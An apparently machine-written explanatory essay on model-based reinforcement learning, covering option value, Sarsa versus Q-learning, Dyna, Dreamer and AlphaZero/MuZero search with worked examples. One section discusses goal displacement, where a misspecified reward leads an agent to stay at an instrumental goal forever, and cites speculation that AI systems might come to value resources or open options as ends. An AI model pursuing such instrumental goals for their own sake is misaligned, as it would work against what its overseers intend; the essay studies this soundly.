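# Planning with Learned Models and the Value of Keeping Options Open

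## What is an open choice worth, and where does an agent keep that value?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent might be a program that plays chess or a controller for a robot arm. At each step it takes an action, its situation changes, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Most actions matter mainly because of what they lead to, so the agent needs an estimate of how much reward lies ahead of each situation. It can train a function, called a critic, to store these estimates, or it can search ahead with a model, the part of an agent that predicts what follows from an action, and compute an estimate when it has to act.

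*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) separates two uses of a model. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model forward from its current state to choose one action, and usually discards the resulting estimates afterwards. In background planning, the agent uses the model between decisions to improve a stored critic, whose estimates it looks up when it acts. Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in the early 1990s, is the classic example of background planning. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, searches at decision time using the known rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, does the same with a learned model.

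Whether an agent stores a value or computes it matters a good deal when a situation is valuable for the choices it leaves open. Cash in hand and a free afternoon before a deadline are examples. The value of such things depends on what their owner will do later, after learning more.

### Rewards, policies and values

A state describes everything about the agent's situation that is relevant to what happens next. In state s the agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′, possibly by chance. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, which may be partly random. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the effect with a short corridor that has a goal at one end. With γ = 0 the agent ignores everything beyond the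 next step, and with γ = 1 it has no reason to prefer a short route to a long one.

The value of a policy in state s, Vπ(s), is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π from then on. The optimal value, V⋆(s), is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. Each satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Vπ(s) = average over actions a chosen by π of ( R(s, a) + γ · E Vπ(s′) )

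V⋆(s) = maximum over actions a of ( R(s, a) + γ · E V⋆(s′) )

E stands for the average over the states that may follow. Both equations define a state's value in terms of its successors' values, so an algorithm can compute long-run values one step at a time. The equation for Vπ averages over the actions the agent actually takes, including mistakes, while the equation for V⋆ assumes it takes the best action in every state.

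A critic can also store a separate number for each action in each state, and the optimal version of that number obeys

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E( maximum over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) )

Here the maximum is inside the average because the agent finds out which state has occurred before it chooses the best action for that state, and this order creates the option value.

### Option value

Option value is the extra expected reward that an agent gets from being able to choose later, after learning more. In symbols it is the expected maximum minus the maximum expectation:

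option value = E( maximum over a of reward ) − maximum over a of E( reward )

The first term is the value for an agent that sees how things turned out before picking the best action, and the second is the value for an agent that must pick one action for all cases. The difference is never negative, because no single action can do better than picking the best action in each case.

The idea comes from environmental economics, where it is called "quasi-option value". The OECD traces it to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry, and defines it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, consider a planner deciding whether to develop a piece of land. Development is irreversible and brings a known benefit B now and, in the next period, either a gain G with probability p or a loss C with probability 1 − p. A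 planner who waits and learns the outcome before deciding develops only if it is a gain, and so expects pG. A planner who waits but learns nothing expects at best pG − (1 − p)C, if that is positive. The difference, (1 − p)C, is the expected loss the planner avoids by learning the outcome before choosing.

Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to clear up a confusion between this quantity and the net advantage of waiting. The option value in their model is always positive, yet developing at once is still right whenever B exceeds (1 − p)C. What they do show is that a planner who ignores the prospect of news always understates the case for waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, draws a similar line between two established measures. The quasi-option value captures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while the option value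 of the investment literature captures the net value of waiting itself. (Reinforcement learning has yet another use for the word: its "options" are multi-step actions that an agent runs as a unit, and they have nothing to do with option value.)

Option value disappears when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose every action has one certain result and the agent knows all the rewards, which never change. The agent can then pick the best path at the start. Removing every action off that path would not reduce its total reward, because it would never have taken those actions. The expected maximum equals the maximum expectation because there is only one case to average over.

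When an agent with one fixed and known goal passes through a state with many exits, it needs only one of them, and the others add nothing to its reward. This is consistent with a well-known result from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), who report that, in environments the agent can fully observe, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive. Their result is about many possible reward functions. States with many exits lie on the way to many different goals, so a goal drawn at random probably lies beyond one of them.

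### An agent that can settle or wait

A small example makes the quantities concrete. An agent has two actions at the start. "Settle" pays 6 and ends the episode. "Wait" pays nothing at first and then shows the agent a signal, L or R, each with probability one half. The agent answers with a move, which is also L or R. A matching move pays 10 and any other pays 0. There is no discounting. (With discounting, waiting would be worth 10γ, and impatience alone would favour settling if γ were below 0.6.)

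An agent that reacts to the signal always matches it, so for this agent waiting is worth 10. An agent that fixes its move in advance matches half the time and gets 5 on average. The option value of waiting is therefore 10 − 5 = 5, and for the agent that reacts, the net advantage of waiting over settling is 10 − 6 = 4. The agent with the fixed plan should settle, because 6 is more than 5. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions that ignores what the agent observes along the way, and some planners with learned models search only over such plans.

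Now suppose the agent stores values instead, in a critic trained on its own past behaviour. If its policy matches the signal with probability p, waiting has earned it 10p on average, so the critic stores that value. The critic ranks settling above waiting when p is below 0.6. If the agent picks by coin flip, p is 0.5 and the stored value is 5.

The stored 5 accurately predicts what this agent would earn if it waited and then kept flipping coins. It is wrong only as an estimate of what waiting could be worth if the agent chose well afterwards. The same gap appears in a standard teaching example, where an agent walks beside a cliff and occasionally takes a random step. A critic trained on the agent's actual results leads it along a longer path away from the edge, because its random steps sometimes send it over. A critic whose estimates are calculated as if every later step were the best one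 leads it along the short path by the edge. The agent with the first critic collects more reward during training, so a low estimate of a risky position can be useful while the agent still takes random steps.

Searching ahead changes the agent's choice only if the search goes far enough. Suppose the agent uses the critic with p = 0.5 and looks one step ahead with a correct model. The model predicts that waiting leads to signal L or signal R. The search stops there and uses the leaf value, which is the critic's estimate at the point where a search ends. Both leaf values are 5, so the agent values waiting at 5 and settles, as it would have without searching.

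A two-step search continues past the signal. After L, it compares the two moves, which are worth 10 and 0, and keeps the 10. It does the same after R. Setting a state's value to that of its best action is called a maximizing backup. The average over the two signals is now 10, so the agent waits. The estimate improved with the same critic because the search reached the later choice and took the maximum there.

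By Murphy's general bound, one maximizing backup in every state reduces the largest error in a set of stored values to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, two steps of search could still leave 81 per cent of the critic's largest error. In the settle-or-wait example, γ is 1 and one step removes none of the error. Two steps remove all of it because they reach the end of the episode, where the search needs no stored estimate.

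The type of search matters as well as its depth. Alver and Precup point out that some decision-time planners simulate many futures under a fixed policy and average the results, without searching over later actions. If the agent simulated waiting this way, with a policy that flips a coin after the signal, the simulations would average 5 no matter how many it ran. A decision-time planner finds the full value of an open choice only if it optimizes over that choice.

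### Where the maximum enters

Stored values can include option value, as computed values can, if the calculation behind them takes a maximum over later actions. A critic can learn such values when its training uses that maximum.

Two textbook algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, show the contrast. Both keep a table with one entry for each action in each state, and after every step they move the entry for the action just taken slightly towards a target. Sarsa's (state, action, reward, state, action) target is the reward plus the discounted entry for the next action the agent chooses. Q-learning instead uses the reward plus the discounted entry for the best next action, whether or not the agent chooses it.

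Suppose an agent makes every decision by coin flip and has already learned that, after the signal, matching is worth 10 and mismatching 0. Each time the agent waits, Sarsa's target is 10 if the coin then picks the match and 0 if it doesn't, so its value for waiting hovers around 5. Q-learning's target is 10 every time, so it learns a value of 10 from the same data. Q-learning learns the full value of the later choice even though it is model-free, meaning that it uses no model and does no planning.

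A critic trained on the agent's own policy stores the return the agent has been getting. Q-learning takes the maximum over later actions during training and stores the resulting value, while a search over later actions takes the maximum when the agent acts. Real systems mix these. For example, an agent that looks one step ahead and then relies on a Q-learning critic is planning, but its maximum over later actions comes from training.

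The gap between Sarsa and Q-learning can also close. As an agent's policy improves, p rises, and so does 10p, the value of waiting under that policy. If the agent moves at random a tenth of the time after the signal and otherwise takes its best-looking move, it matches 95 per cent of the time, and waiting is worth 9.5. Murphy notes that Sarsa also reaches the optimal values if the agent never stops exploring but does so less and less often. Q-learning has a weaker condition: every action in every state must keep recurring in the data, and the learning rate must shrink properly. These guarantees hold when the values are stored in a table, but with neural networks the updates can diverge.

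An agent must keep trying every action, or it may never correct a low estimate of what waiting is worth. If its critic values waiting at 5 and settling at 6, the agent settles. It then never sees a signal or moves after one, so it never collects the data that would raise the 5. Q-learning has the same weakness. If the first few waits end in mismatches, the entry for waiting stays near 0, and an agent that always takes the best-looking action will not wait again. The usual remedy is to act at random some of the time. An agent that chooses randomly between two actions in a tenth of its decisions waits in about 50 of every 1,000 episodes, which is enough to learn the value of waiting, though slowly.

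Fisher and Hanemann call the economic version of this problem "dependent learning", where only acting produces the information. In their offshore oil example, nobody can find out whether a field holds oil in commercial quantities without drilling some exploratory wells, which strengthens the case for drilling a few. By the same reasoning, an agent that is unsure what waiting is worth has a reason to wait sometimes.

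A model does not automatically solve this either. If the designer supplies the model, as with the rules of chess, the agent can work out what follows the signal without ever having waited. But a learned model needs data, and an agent that always settles has no data about what follows the signal. A two-step search would then rely on predictions based on little or no data.

Taking a maximum favours overestimates. Suppose a state offers ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, so the state looks valuable only because it offers many actions. With two actions, the average is about 0.6. This effect, called maximization bias, occurs in both Q-learning and search whenever they compare noisy estimates. It overvalues states with many choices, which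 is the opposite of the coin-flipping critic's error.

### When the payoff falls

So far the danger has been a stored value that is too low. If the payoff for a matching move drops from 10 to 4 and nothing else changes, waiting is worth 4 to an agent that reacts to the signal, so the agent should settle for 6. The option value of waiting is still positive, at 4 − 2 = 2, which supports Fisher and Hanemann's warning that a positive option value is not by itself a reason to wait.

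What each method does just after the change depends on where it got its number.

| How the agent values waiting | Estimate and choice at payoff 10 | Estimate and choice just after the drop to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic trained on a coin-flipping policy | 5, settles | 5, settles |
| One step of search onto that critic | 5, settles | 5, settles |
| Q-learning critic | 10, waits | 10, waits |
| Two steps of search, updated reward model | 10, waits | 4, settles |
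| Two steps of search, outdated reward model | 10, waits | 10, waits |

The Q-learning agent keeps waiting because its table still holds the old value of 10. The coin-flipping critic is also out of date, since waiting would now earn its policy only 2, but it happens to favor the right action. A two-step search uses the new payoff to find the right action, provided that the reward model, the part of a learned model that predicts immediate reward, already reflects the change. If it doesn't, the search computes the old 10 with more work. An agent with an updated reward model would also get 10 if it searched only one step ahead and then used the Q-learning critic's value, because the search would stop before reaching the changed payoff. Several experiments have changed the rewards in this way after training agents to see which ones adjust.

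An agent that overestimates the value of waiting keeps waiting, and each payoff of 4 lowers its estimates. This correction is slow. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, the entry for a matching move needs eleven visits to fall from 10 to below 6, separately for each signal, and the entry for waiting lags behind both. An agent that underestimates the value of waiting stops waiting, so it no longer sees the payoffs that would correct its estimate, and the error can last indefinitely.

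### When a means becomes an end

In the example, waiting is valuable only because of the payoff that can follow, so its value should fall when the payoff falls. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the general point with a trip to buy chocolate. Someone who wants chocolate pockets the car keys, but puts them back on hearing that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's stock. The keys had instrumental value as a means to the chocolate, which had terminal value as an end. On Yudkowsky's account, instrumental value is only a computational shortcut. A planner may store it for convenience, but should discard the stored value and recompute it when the means no longer leads to the end.

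Terminalization happens when an agent comes to value for itself something it had valued as a means. The Alignment Forum's wiki has an older name for it, *Subgoal stomp*, and gives "goal displacement" as the more standard term. The Q-learning agent that waits after the payoff has dropped has a stale critic, which makes a false prediction about future reward that experience will correct. This is not yet terminalization. If the agent's reward model instead came to credit waiting itself with a reward of 3, then after the drop a perfectly accurate two-step search would value waiting at 3 + 4 = 7, which is more than the alternative's 6. The agent would keep waiting and collecting 4, because its prediction of the later payoff would already be correct. The two agents behave identically just after a change, and behave differently only once each has had time to learn the new payoff.

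*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three states to show how much damage a small error of this type can do. An agent spends most of its time in a "common" state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an "instrumental goal", where the reward is −1 per step, and then a "terminal goal", where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state for a long time. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but the best policy passes through it quickly and collects M on each round.

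A reward function might mistakenly give the instrumental goal a reward of M/20. If M is 100 and the agent typically spends 1,000 steps in the common state, a full round earns about 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the faulty reward therefore stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in this environment when the faulty reward mixes in any fixed share of the optimal value, however small, provided M is large enough and visits to the terminal goal are rare enough. Their proof covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever high rewards are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding states are easy to revisit.

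The error in their analysis comes from outside the agent's planning. People often choose things for what they lead to, and common methods of learning a reward function from human choices then count that instrumental value as reward. Training could also lead an agent itself to treat means as ends. The essay *What goals will AIs have?* (2025) includes the hypothesis that aims useful in many settings, such as learning things or gathering resources, could become goals in their own right in future systems. Three contributors guessed that, in a hypothetical system, the chance of such goals, or other stand-ins for what training rewarded, featuring prominently was 50, 80 and 50 per cent. Keeping options open is also useful in many settings, so it is a natural candidate for such a goal.

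Planning might offer some protection against wanting open choices for their own sake. An agent that recomputes the value of waiting from its current model and rewards has less need of a stored value, which could persist after the reasons for it are gone. But a search takes its rewards from a reward model and its leaf values from a critic, and training may already have built the value of keeping options open into either one. The questions about Dyna, AlphaZero, MuZero and their relatives are therefore whether searching ahead gives a sounder estimate of what open choices are worth, and whether recomputing that estimate makes an agent less likely to want the choices for their own sake.

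## Does Dyna compute value when it acts, or store it?

Dyna, AlphaZero and MuZero all plan with a model. AlphaZero and MuZero search for their next move, but Dyna is a background planner, and in its classic form it does not search ahead from its current situation. The abstract of Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) states that "no planning intervenes between perception and action". His earlier paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), makes this easy to misunderstand because it describes Dyna as a combination of trial-and-error learning and "execution-time planning".

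The two descriptions are compatible, because Dyna plans while acting in the world. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, describe it as doing some planning before each real action. However, Dyna's simulated experience can start in any state, and the results go into a critic that covers all states. A simulated step may be relevant to the next decision, but nothing directs the simulation toward that decision.

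### Dyna-Q step by step

Dyna-Q is Q-learning with a learned model added. The agent repeats the following loop, in which Q(s, a) is its table entry for action a in state s:

1. In state s, the agent reads the entries for the available actions and takes the action a with the highest one, apart from any exploration.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s′, and updates the entry for what it just did: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β( r + γ · maximum over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ), where β is the learning rate.
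3. It records in its model that action a in state s led to r and s′.
4. It picks k states and actions, uses the model to predict the reward and next state for each, and applies the update from step 2 to these simulated transitions.
5. It returns to step 1 and acts from the revised table.

The planning happens in step 4. Each simulated transition looks only one step ahead, which is often too short to reach the choice that matters. Sutton calls the process "relaxation planning", a series of shallow searches that eventually gives the same result as one arbitrarily deep search. This works because the agent stores each result, so the next search can build on it. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto describe a close relative of step 4 that updates a table using only randomly chosen simulated transitions. They state that it converges to the best policy for the model under the same conditions that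 Q-learning needs to converge in the real environment. If the model is wrong, that policy may be poor in reality.

### Settling or waiting, with replay

In the settle-or-wait example, settling earns a reward of 6, and waiting earns 10 if the agent then matches the signal. Suppose a Dyna-Q agent starts with every entry at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. It settles once. It then waits four times and sees each signal twice, matching it the first time and mismatching it the second. After these five episodes, its entries are 0.6 for settling, 1 for each matching move, and only 0.19 for waiting, so it would settle if it acted now.

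The agent now replays its experience without acting again. In each round it simulates every action in every state once, beginning with the moves after the signal. The entries for the matching moves climb towards 10. When the agent simulates waiting, the model produces a signal and the update uses the higher of the two entries for that signal, so the entry for waiting also climbs, a little later. After 14 rounds the entry for waiting overtakes the entry for settling, 4.9 to 4.8. After 50 rounds waiting is at 9.7 and settling is at 6.0.

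The agent will therefore wait the next time it acts, and it only needs to compare two stored numbers to decide this. Simulated updates have added nearly all of the option value to the table without any further real experience. They can do this because each one draws the signal first and then takes the maximum, the same order as in the definition of option value.

Dyna-Q's estimates can depend on the kind of model it uses. Silver and colleagues describe a version that samples from all the transitions it has recorded, while the version Alver and Precup tested keeps only the latest outcome of each action. Both versions give the right answer in this example because both signals lead to 10. If a match were rewarded only after L, waiting would be worth 5, but an agent that remembered only the latest signal would move its estimate towards 10 or 0.

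Dyna-Q still has to explore, as Q-learning does, because replay cannot supply outcomes the agent has never seen. Sutton's remedy is to add an exploration bonus of ε√n to the reward in each update, where ε is a small constant and n is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that state. The agent also simulates actions it has never tried, so that the bonus for trying them spreads back through the table. Because the bonus keeps growing, the agent eventually tries even actions with very low entries.

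Sutton tested this in a maze that had only a long path to the goal for the first 3,000 steps, after which a shortcut opened. Of three Dyna agents, only the one with the bonus found the shortcut. It collected reward slightly more slowly before the shortcut opened, and Sutton expected it to do worse than plain Dyna-Q in a world that never changes. With the bonus, the table also no longer predicts task reward alone, because the bonus raises the value of actions just for being untried.

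### Storing a policy as well

The update in the loop above takes a maximum, but a Dyna agent can also work without one. One example is Dyna-AHC, which Sutton (1990) calls Dyna-PI in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*. It stores a policy and a separate critic, which estimates how much reward the current policy will get, mistakes included. After each real or simulated step, the agent makes the action it took more likely if the result was better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it was worse.

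In the settle-or-wait example, an agent of this kind initially values waiting at 5 if it flips a coin to choose its action after the signal. In simulation, matching the signal returns more than this estimate and mismatching returns less, so the policy learns to match, and the stored value of waiting rises towards 10. The critic doesn't take a maximum, so its estimate includes option value only as the policy improves, later than it would with a maximum.

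Sutton's best-known learning curves come from Dyna-AHC, whose agent had to cross a 6-by-9 maze to reach a goal with a reward of 1. Sutton compared 0, 10 and 100 simulated steps per real step, averaging over 100 runs. With 100 simulated steps, the agent had usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, an agent with no planning had learned only the last step before the goal, while the planning agent had already worked out much of the route. This is good evidence that replay reduces the real experience an agent needs, but it isn't evidence about option value, because the maze has one fixed goal and nothing unexpected happens once the agent has learned it.

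### Dyna-2 adds a temporary memory

Dyna-2, which Silver and colleagues designed for the game of Go, does compute values for the current decision. It values an action by adding the estimates from two memories. It trains the permanent memory on real experience. Before each move, it simulates complete episodes from the current state until it runs out of time, and uses them to train a temporary memory that corrects the permanent one. It clears the temporary memory at the start of each real episode.

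Both memories learn by Sarsa, so neither uses a maximum. In its simulations, Silver and colleagues' agent picked a random move 30 per cent of the time and the move it rated highest otherwise. With these settings, an agent in the settle-or-wait example would learn to match in 85 per cent of its simulated episodes. It would value waiting at 8.5, which is 1.5 less than it would be without the random moves. If its permanent memory held the coin-flipper's 5, the temporary memory would add about 3.5, and the agent would wait.

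The Go experiments compare the two memories cleanly because both can use the same features, which are small patterns of stones up to 3 by 3 points. Silver and colleagues trained the permanent memory on 100,000 games of self-play. With only that memory, the program won 5 per cent of its games against GnuGo, a standard benchmark program. With only the temporary memory, using the same kind of features, it slightly outperformed UCT, the leading tree search method at the time. It performed best with both memories.

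One reason is that a pattern's usual value can differ from its value in a particular position. Go players normally consider the "empty triangle" a bad shape, and the permanent memory can learn this, but in some positions it is a good move, and the temporary memory can learn that during the game. Silver and colleagues also tried a full-width search up to six moves deep, using the permanent memory to evaluate the leaf positions, and Dyna-2 beat it by a wide margin. They point out that the consequences of a move in Go may take tens or even hundreds of moves to appear, which is further ahead than such a search can look.

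These results support the idea that recomputing values from the current state can correct a weak critic. However, the features in the permanent memory were too simple to represent Go positions well, so there was a lot to correct. Winning rates also don't measure how much of the gain came from valuing open choices better rather than from judging other aspects of the position better.

### How Dreamer acts

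Dreamer agents use their models heavily but leave the planning out when they act. A Dreamer agent has a world model, which predicts what will happen and what reward will follow, an actor, which is its policy, and a critic. It trains the actor and critic on imagined experience that the world model generates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the critic's training target as

V_t = r_t + γ( (1 − λ) · V(z_{t+1}) + λ · V_{t+1} )

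Here r_t is the predicted reward, V(z_{t+1}) is the critic's estimate for the next imagined state, and V_{t+1} is the same target calculated one step later. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the target gives to rewards further along the imagined sequence. At the end of the sequence, the critic's estimate stands in for all later rewards, like a leaf value in a search.

This target has no maximum. The actor chooses the imagined actions, so the critic estimates the return the actor will get, as in Dyna-AHC. This estimate comes to include option value as the actor learns to respond better to what it observes.

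*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the latest version, Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft entirely from recorded data. According to Murphy, the data consists of 2,500 hours of people playing. The world model first learns to predict video from past frames and actions. The agent then learns to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards. Finally, it improves its policy on imagined sequences that start from recorded situations, while the large network behind the world model stays frozen. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without practising in the game.

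Dreamer 4 acts by sampling from its trained policy, without imagining possible futures from its current position and comparing them. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026), which builds on the previous version, DreamerV3, describes acting in that version as a single forward pass through the networks, with no imagination training at deployment. A trained Dreamer agent does not use its critic when it acts. If it waits for the signal, it does so because training made waiting likely, and it does not calculate the value of waiting at that moment.

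A design can fall between computing value when the agent acts and storing it. For example, *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies model-based reinforcement learning at test time to DreamerV3 and two related agents. The table below describes the standard designs.

| Agent | What it stores | What it computes to choose an action | What its simulations update |
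|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q | Critic and model | Nothing new; it compares stored entries | The critic, using a maximizing backup |
| Dyna-AHC | Critic, policy and model | Nothing new; it follows the stored policy | The critic and the policy |
| Dyna-2 | Permanent memory and model | A correction, from episodes simulated from the current state | The temporary memory, which lasts until the episode ends |
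| Dreamer 4 | Policy, critic and world model | Nothing new; it samples from the stored policy | The policy and the critic, during training |
| AlphaZero and MuZero | Networks that estimate values and suggest moves | A search tree from the current position | The values in the tree |

### Does it matter when an agent plans?

Alver and Precup first published a comparison of the two kinds of planning in 2022, then changed one of their main conclusions in an August 2024 revision, retitled *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*. The simplest form of decision-time planning did worse than the simplest form of background planning in the original version, but the two perform equally well in the revision.

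The simple background planner in both versions is Dyna-Q. The simple decision-time planner is online Monte-Carlo planning, an algorithm from the 1990s. It simulates each action, follows some policy for the rest of the episode, averages the results, and takes the action with the best average. In the original version, that policy was arbitrary and fixed. This amounts to one round of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Dyna-Q comes closer to value iteration, which repeats the maximizing backup in every state until the values stop changing.

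One round can undervalue waiting because its simulations follow a fixed policy and leave out the planning the planner would do later. In the settle-or-wait example, these simulations can give waiting a value of only 5, even though the planner, if it waited, would compare the two moves after the signal and choose correctly.

In the revised version, the simulations follow a table that the agent keeps improving with Q-learning. Once matching has a higher value than mismatching in the table, simulated waits return 10. This change probably explains why the gap closed.

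The revision also includes a short proof about what Alver and Precup call "value-equivalent" models. A model is value-equivalent if its best policy also earns the highest possible value in the real environment, even if the model is wrong about many details. They prove that once both planners have value-equivalent models, their final policies perform equally well. This follows directly from the definition, assuming each planner finds the best policy for its model. The planner with fixed simulations in the original version could not reliably do that.

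Their first experiment agrees with the proof. In a small gridworld, the Monte-Carlo planner simulated 50 episodes per decision and Dyna-Q replayed 100 transitions per step. Over 50 runs the two performed equally well, both on the original task and after the goal moved.

With neural networks, the results favoured decision-time planning. Alver and Precup compared two algorithms that use the same networks and differ only in how they plan. Deep MPC (model-predictive control) runs five steps of best-first search from the current state and uses its critic to value the leaves. Deep Dyna-Q chooses actions directly from its critic's values. Deep MPC trains its critic on batches of 128 real transitions, and deep Dyna-Q adds 128 simulated ones to each batch.

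The tasks were grids in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal cell and nothing if it steps in lava. Alver and Precup ran each comparison 25 times:

- In four environments where the agents trained and tested on the same task, deep MPC did as well as deep Dyna-Q or better.
- In a fifth environment, which has a new lava layout in every episode, the agents trained at one density of lava and then switched to a transposed version of the grid. Deep Dyna-Q did worse both before and after the switch, even though it could keep training.
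- When the agents could not train on the transposed grids at all, deep MPC did significantly better at every density tested.

Alver and Precup offer two explanations. First, a model makes bad predictions early in training. Deep Dyna-Q trains its critic on these predictions, and in a neural network the resulting errors can persist after the model has improved. Deep MPC trains its critic only on real experience, so a bad prediction affects only the current decision. Second, an agent that searches can immediately improve on its stored values in an unfamiliar grid, while an agent that relies only on its critic needs more training first.

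The first explanation may not apply to the best background planners. In an appendix to the original version, Alver and Precup acknowledge that agents such as DreamerV2 train their models for a while before using them, which could reduce or even prevent the damage. They left this period out to keep the comparison fair. Dreamer 4 finishes training its world model before it begins to learn from imagined experience. The experiments therefore show the danger of training a critic on an immature model more clearly than they show any weakness in stored values themselves.

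It is also hard to draw conclusions about option value from these results, because Alver and Precup measured discounted reward. Both deep agents train their critics with a maximum over later actions, so both can store the value of a later choice. But that value has little effect in these grids, because the agent sees the whole layout from above at the start of an episode and receives nothing like the signal along the way. Once it knows how its moves work, it has nothing left to learn before it reaches the goal, so the option value of any position is zero. Deep MPC's higher rewards show that it found better routes, but they don't measure how well it judges the value of an open choice.

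## How does search in AlphaZero and MuZero value a later choice?

Before every move, AlphaZero and MuZero use Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead from the current position. That position is the root of a tree, each branch is an action, and each node is a position reached by a sequence of actions. A later choice is a node with several branches, and its estimated value depends on how the search combines the values of those branches.

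The search values each node by averaging the results of all its visits to that node, though it is often described as taking the value of the best branch, as a maximizing backup would. The average comes close to the best branch's value only once the search spends most of its visits on that branch.

### What the search has to work with

An agent can only build a search tree if it can work out what follows each action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to determine the position after each move, the legal moves, and whether the game has ended. For any position, a neural network produces a policy prior, which is a trained guess at good moves, and a value, which is the critic's estimate of the outcome.

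MuZero has no rules to search with, so it learns three functions instead:

- The representation function turns past observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state, a set of numbers that stands for the current situation.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. It therefore includes the reward model.
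- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy prior and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

Training optimizes the hidden state only to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and policies. The hidden state therefore does not have to resemble the real situation, and it may not contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

MuZero can check which moves are legal at the root, but deeper in the tree it considers every action and relies on the network to give a very low prior to moves that never occurred in training. It also keeps searching after a game ends, relying on the network to keep predicting the same value. So in principle, MuZero could value a position partly for a later move that the rules don't allow, which AlphaZero cannot do. The dynamics function also predicts only one next state for each action, which is a problem when chance affects the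 result.

### One simulation, step by step

The search consists of many simulations, each of which adds one node to the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. A simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The search starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest score, where score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).
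2. **Expansion.** When it takes an action it has not tried from that node before, it works out the position that follows and adds it to the tree as a new node.
3. **Leaf evaluation.** The network gives the new node a policy prior and a value, which serves as the leaf value.
4. **Backup.** The search goes back up to the root. For each action on the path, it adds the discounted rewards between that action and the new node to the discounted leaf value. It then includes this total in the action's average, Q(a), and adds 1 to its visit count, n(a).

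The scoring rule is called PUCT. P(a) is the policy prior for the action, and N is the number of visits to all actions at that node. The number c is about 1.25 and grows very slowly with N. The first part of the score favours actions that have done well so far. The second part is a bonus that is larger for actions with a high prior and shrinks as an action is visited more.

After the last simulation, the agent chooses among the actions at the root by their visit counts, not directly by their values. It can take the most visited action or sample an action in proportion to the visit counts. For Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues raised the visit counts to a power that grew from 1 to 4 during training, which made the agent increasingly likely to choose the most visited action.

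### An average that approaches the maximum

In the settle-or-wait example, settling gives a reward of 6, and waiting gives 10 if the agent then matches the signal. To leave chance out, suppose the agent already knows the signal will be L. Waiting then has no option value in the strict sense, because the agent has nothing left to learn. But the search still has to value a later choice between a move worth 10 and a move worth 0.

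A maximizing backup would value this choice at 10. If the search makes the matching move in 9 of its 10 visits, its average is 9, and if it does so in 99 of 100, the average is 9.9. The average gets closer to 10 as the visits concentrate on the better move, but any visit to the worse one keeps it below 10.

The average also includes the leaf value from the search's first visit to the node. If the critic values the position after waiting at 5, the two averages become about 8.6 and 9.85. The critic's estimate stays in the average, but its weight shrinks with every visit.

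Suppose the agent runs a search of 50 simulations, with a prior of 50 per cent for every action and rewards divided by 10 to fit the scale of the formula. When two scores are tied at the start, it takes the worse action. In the first three simulations, the agent settles. In the fourth, it waits and receives the critic's estimate of 5. In the fifth, it waits again but then makes the wrong move, which lowers the average for waiting to 2.5. It settles four more times before the bonus for waiting is large enough to make it wait again. In that tenth simulation, it finds the reward of 10.

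From then on, waiting gets most of the visits. After 50 simulations, the search has settled 10 times and waited 40 times. Of those 40 visits, 36 led to the matching move, 3 led to a wrong move and 1 returned the critic's original estimate of 5, so their average value is 9.1. An agent that takes the most visited action will wait. One that chooses actions in proportion to their visits will wait 80 per cent of the time, or more than 99 per cent if it first raises the counts to the fourth power.

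An estimate of 9.1 for waiting is well above 6, but it is below a settlement of 9.5, even though waiting is worth 10. Averaging therefore matters most when the alternatives are close in value, or when the search has rarely visited the node where the later choice occurs. Nodes deep in the tree usually have few visits, because each branching above them divides the visits further.

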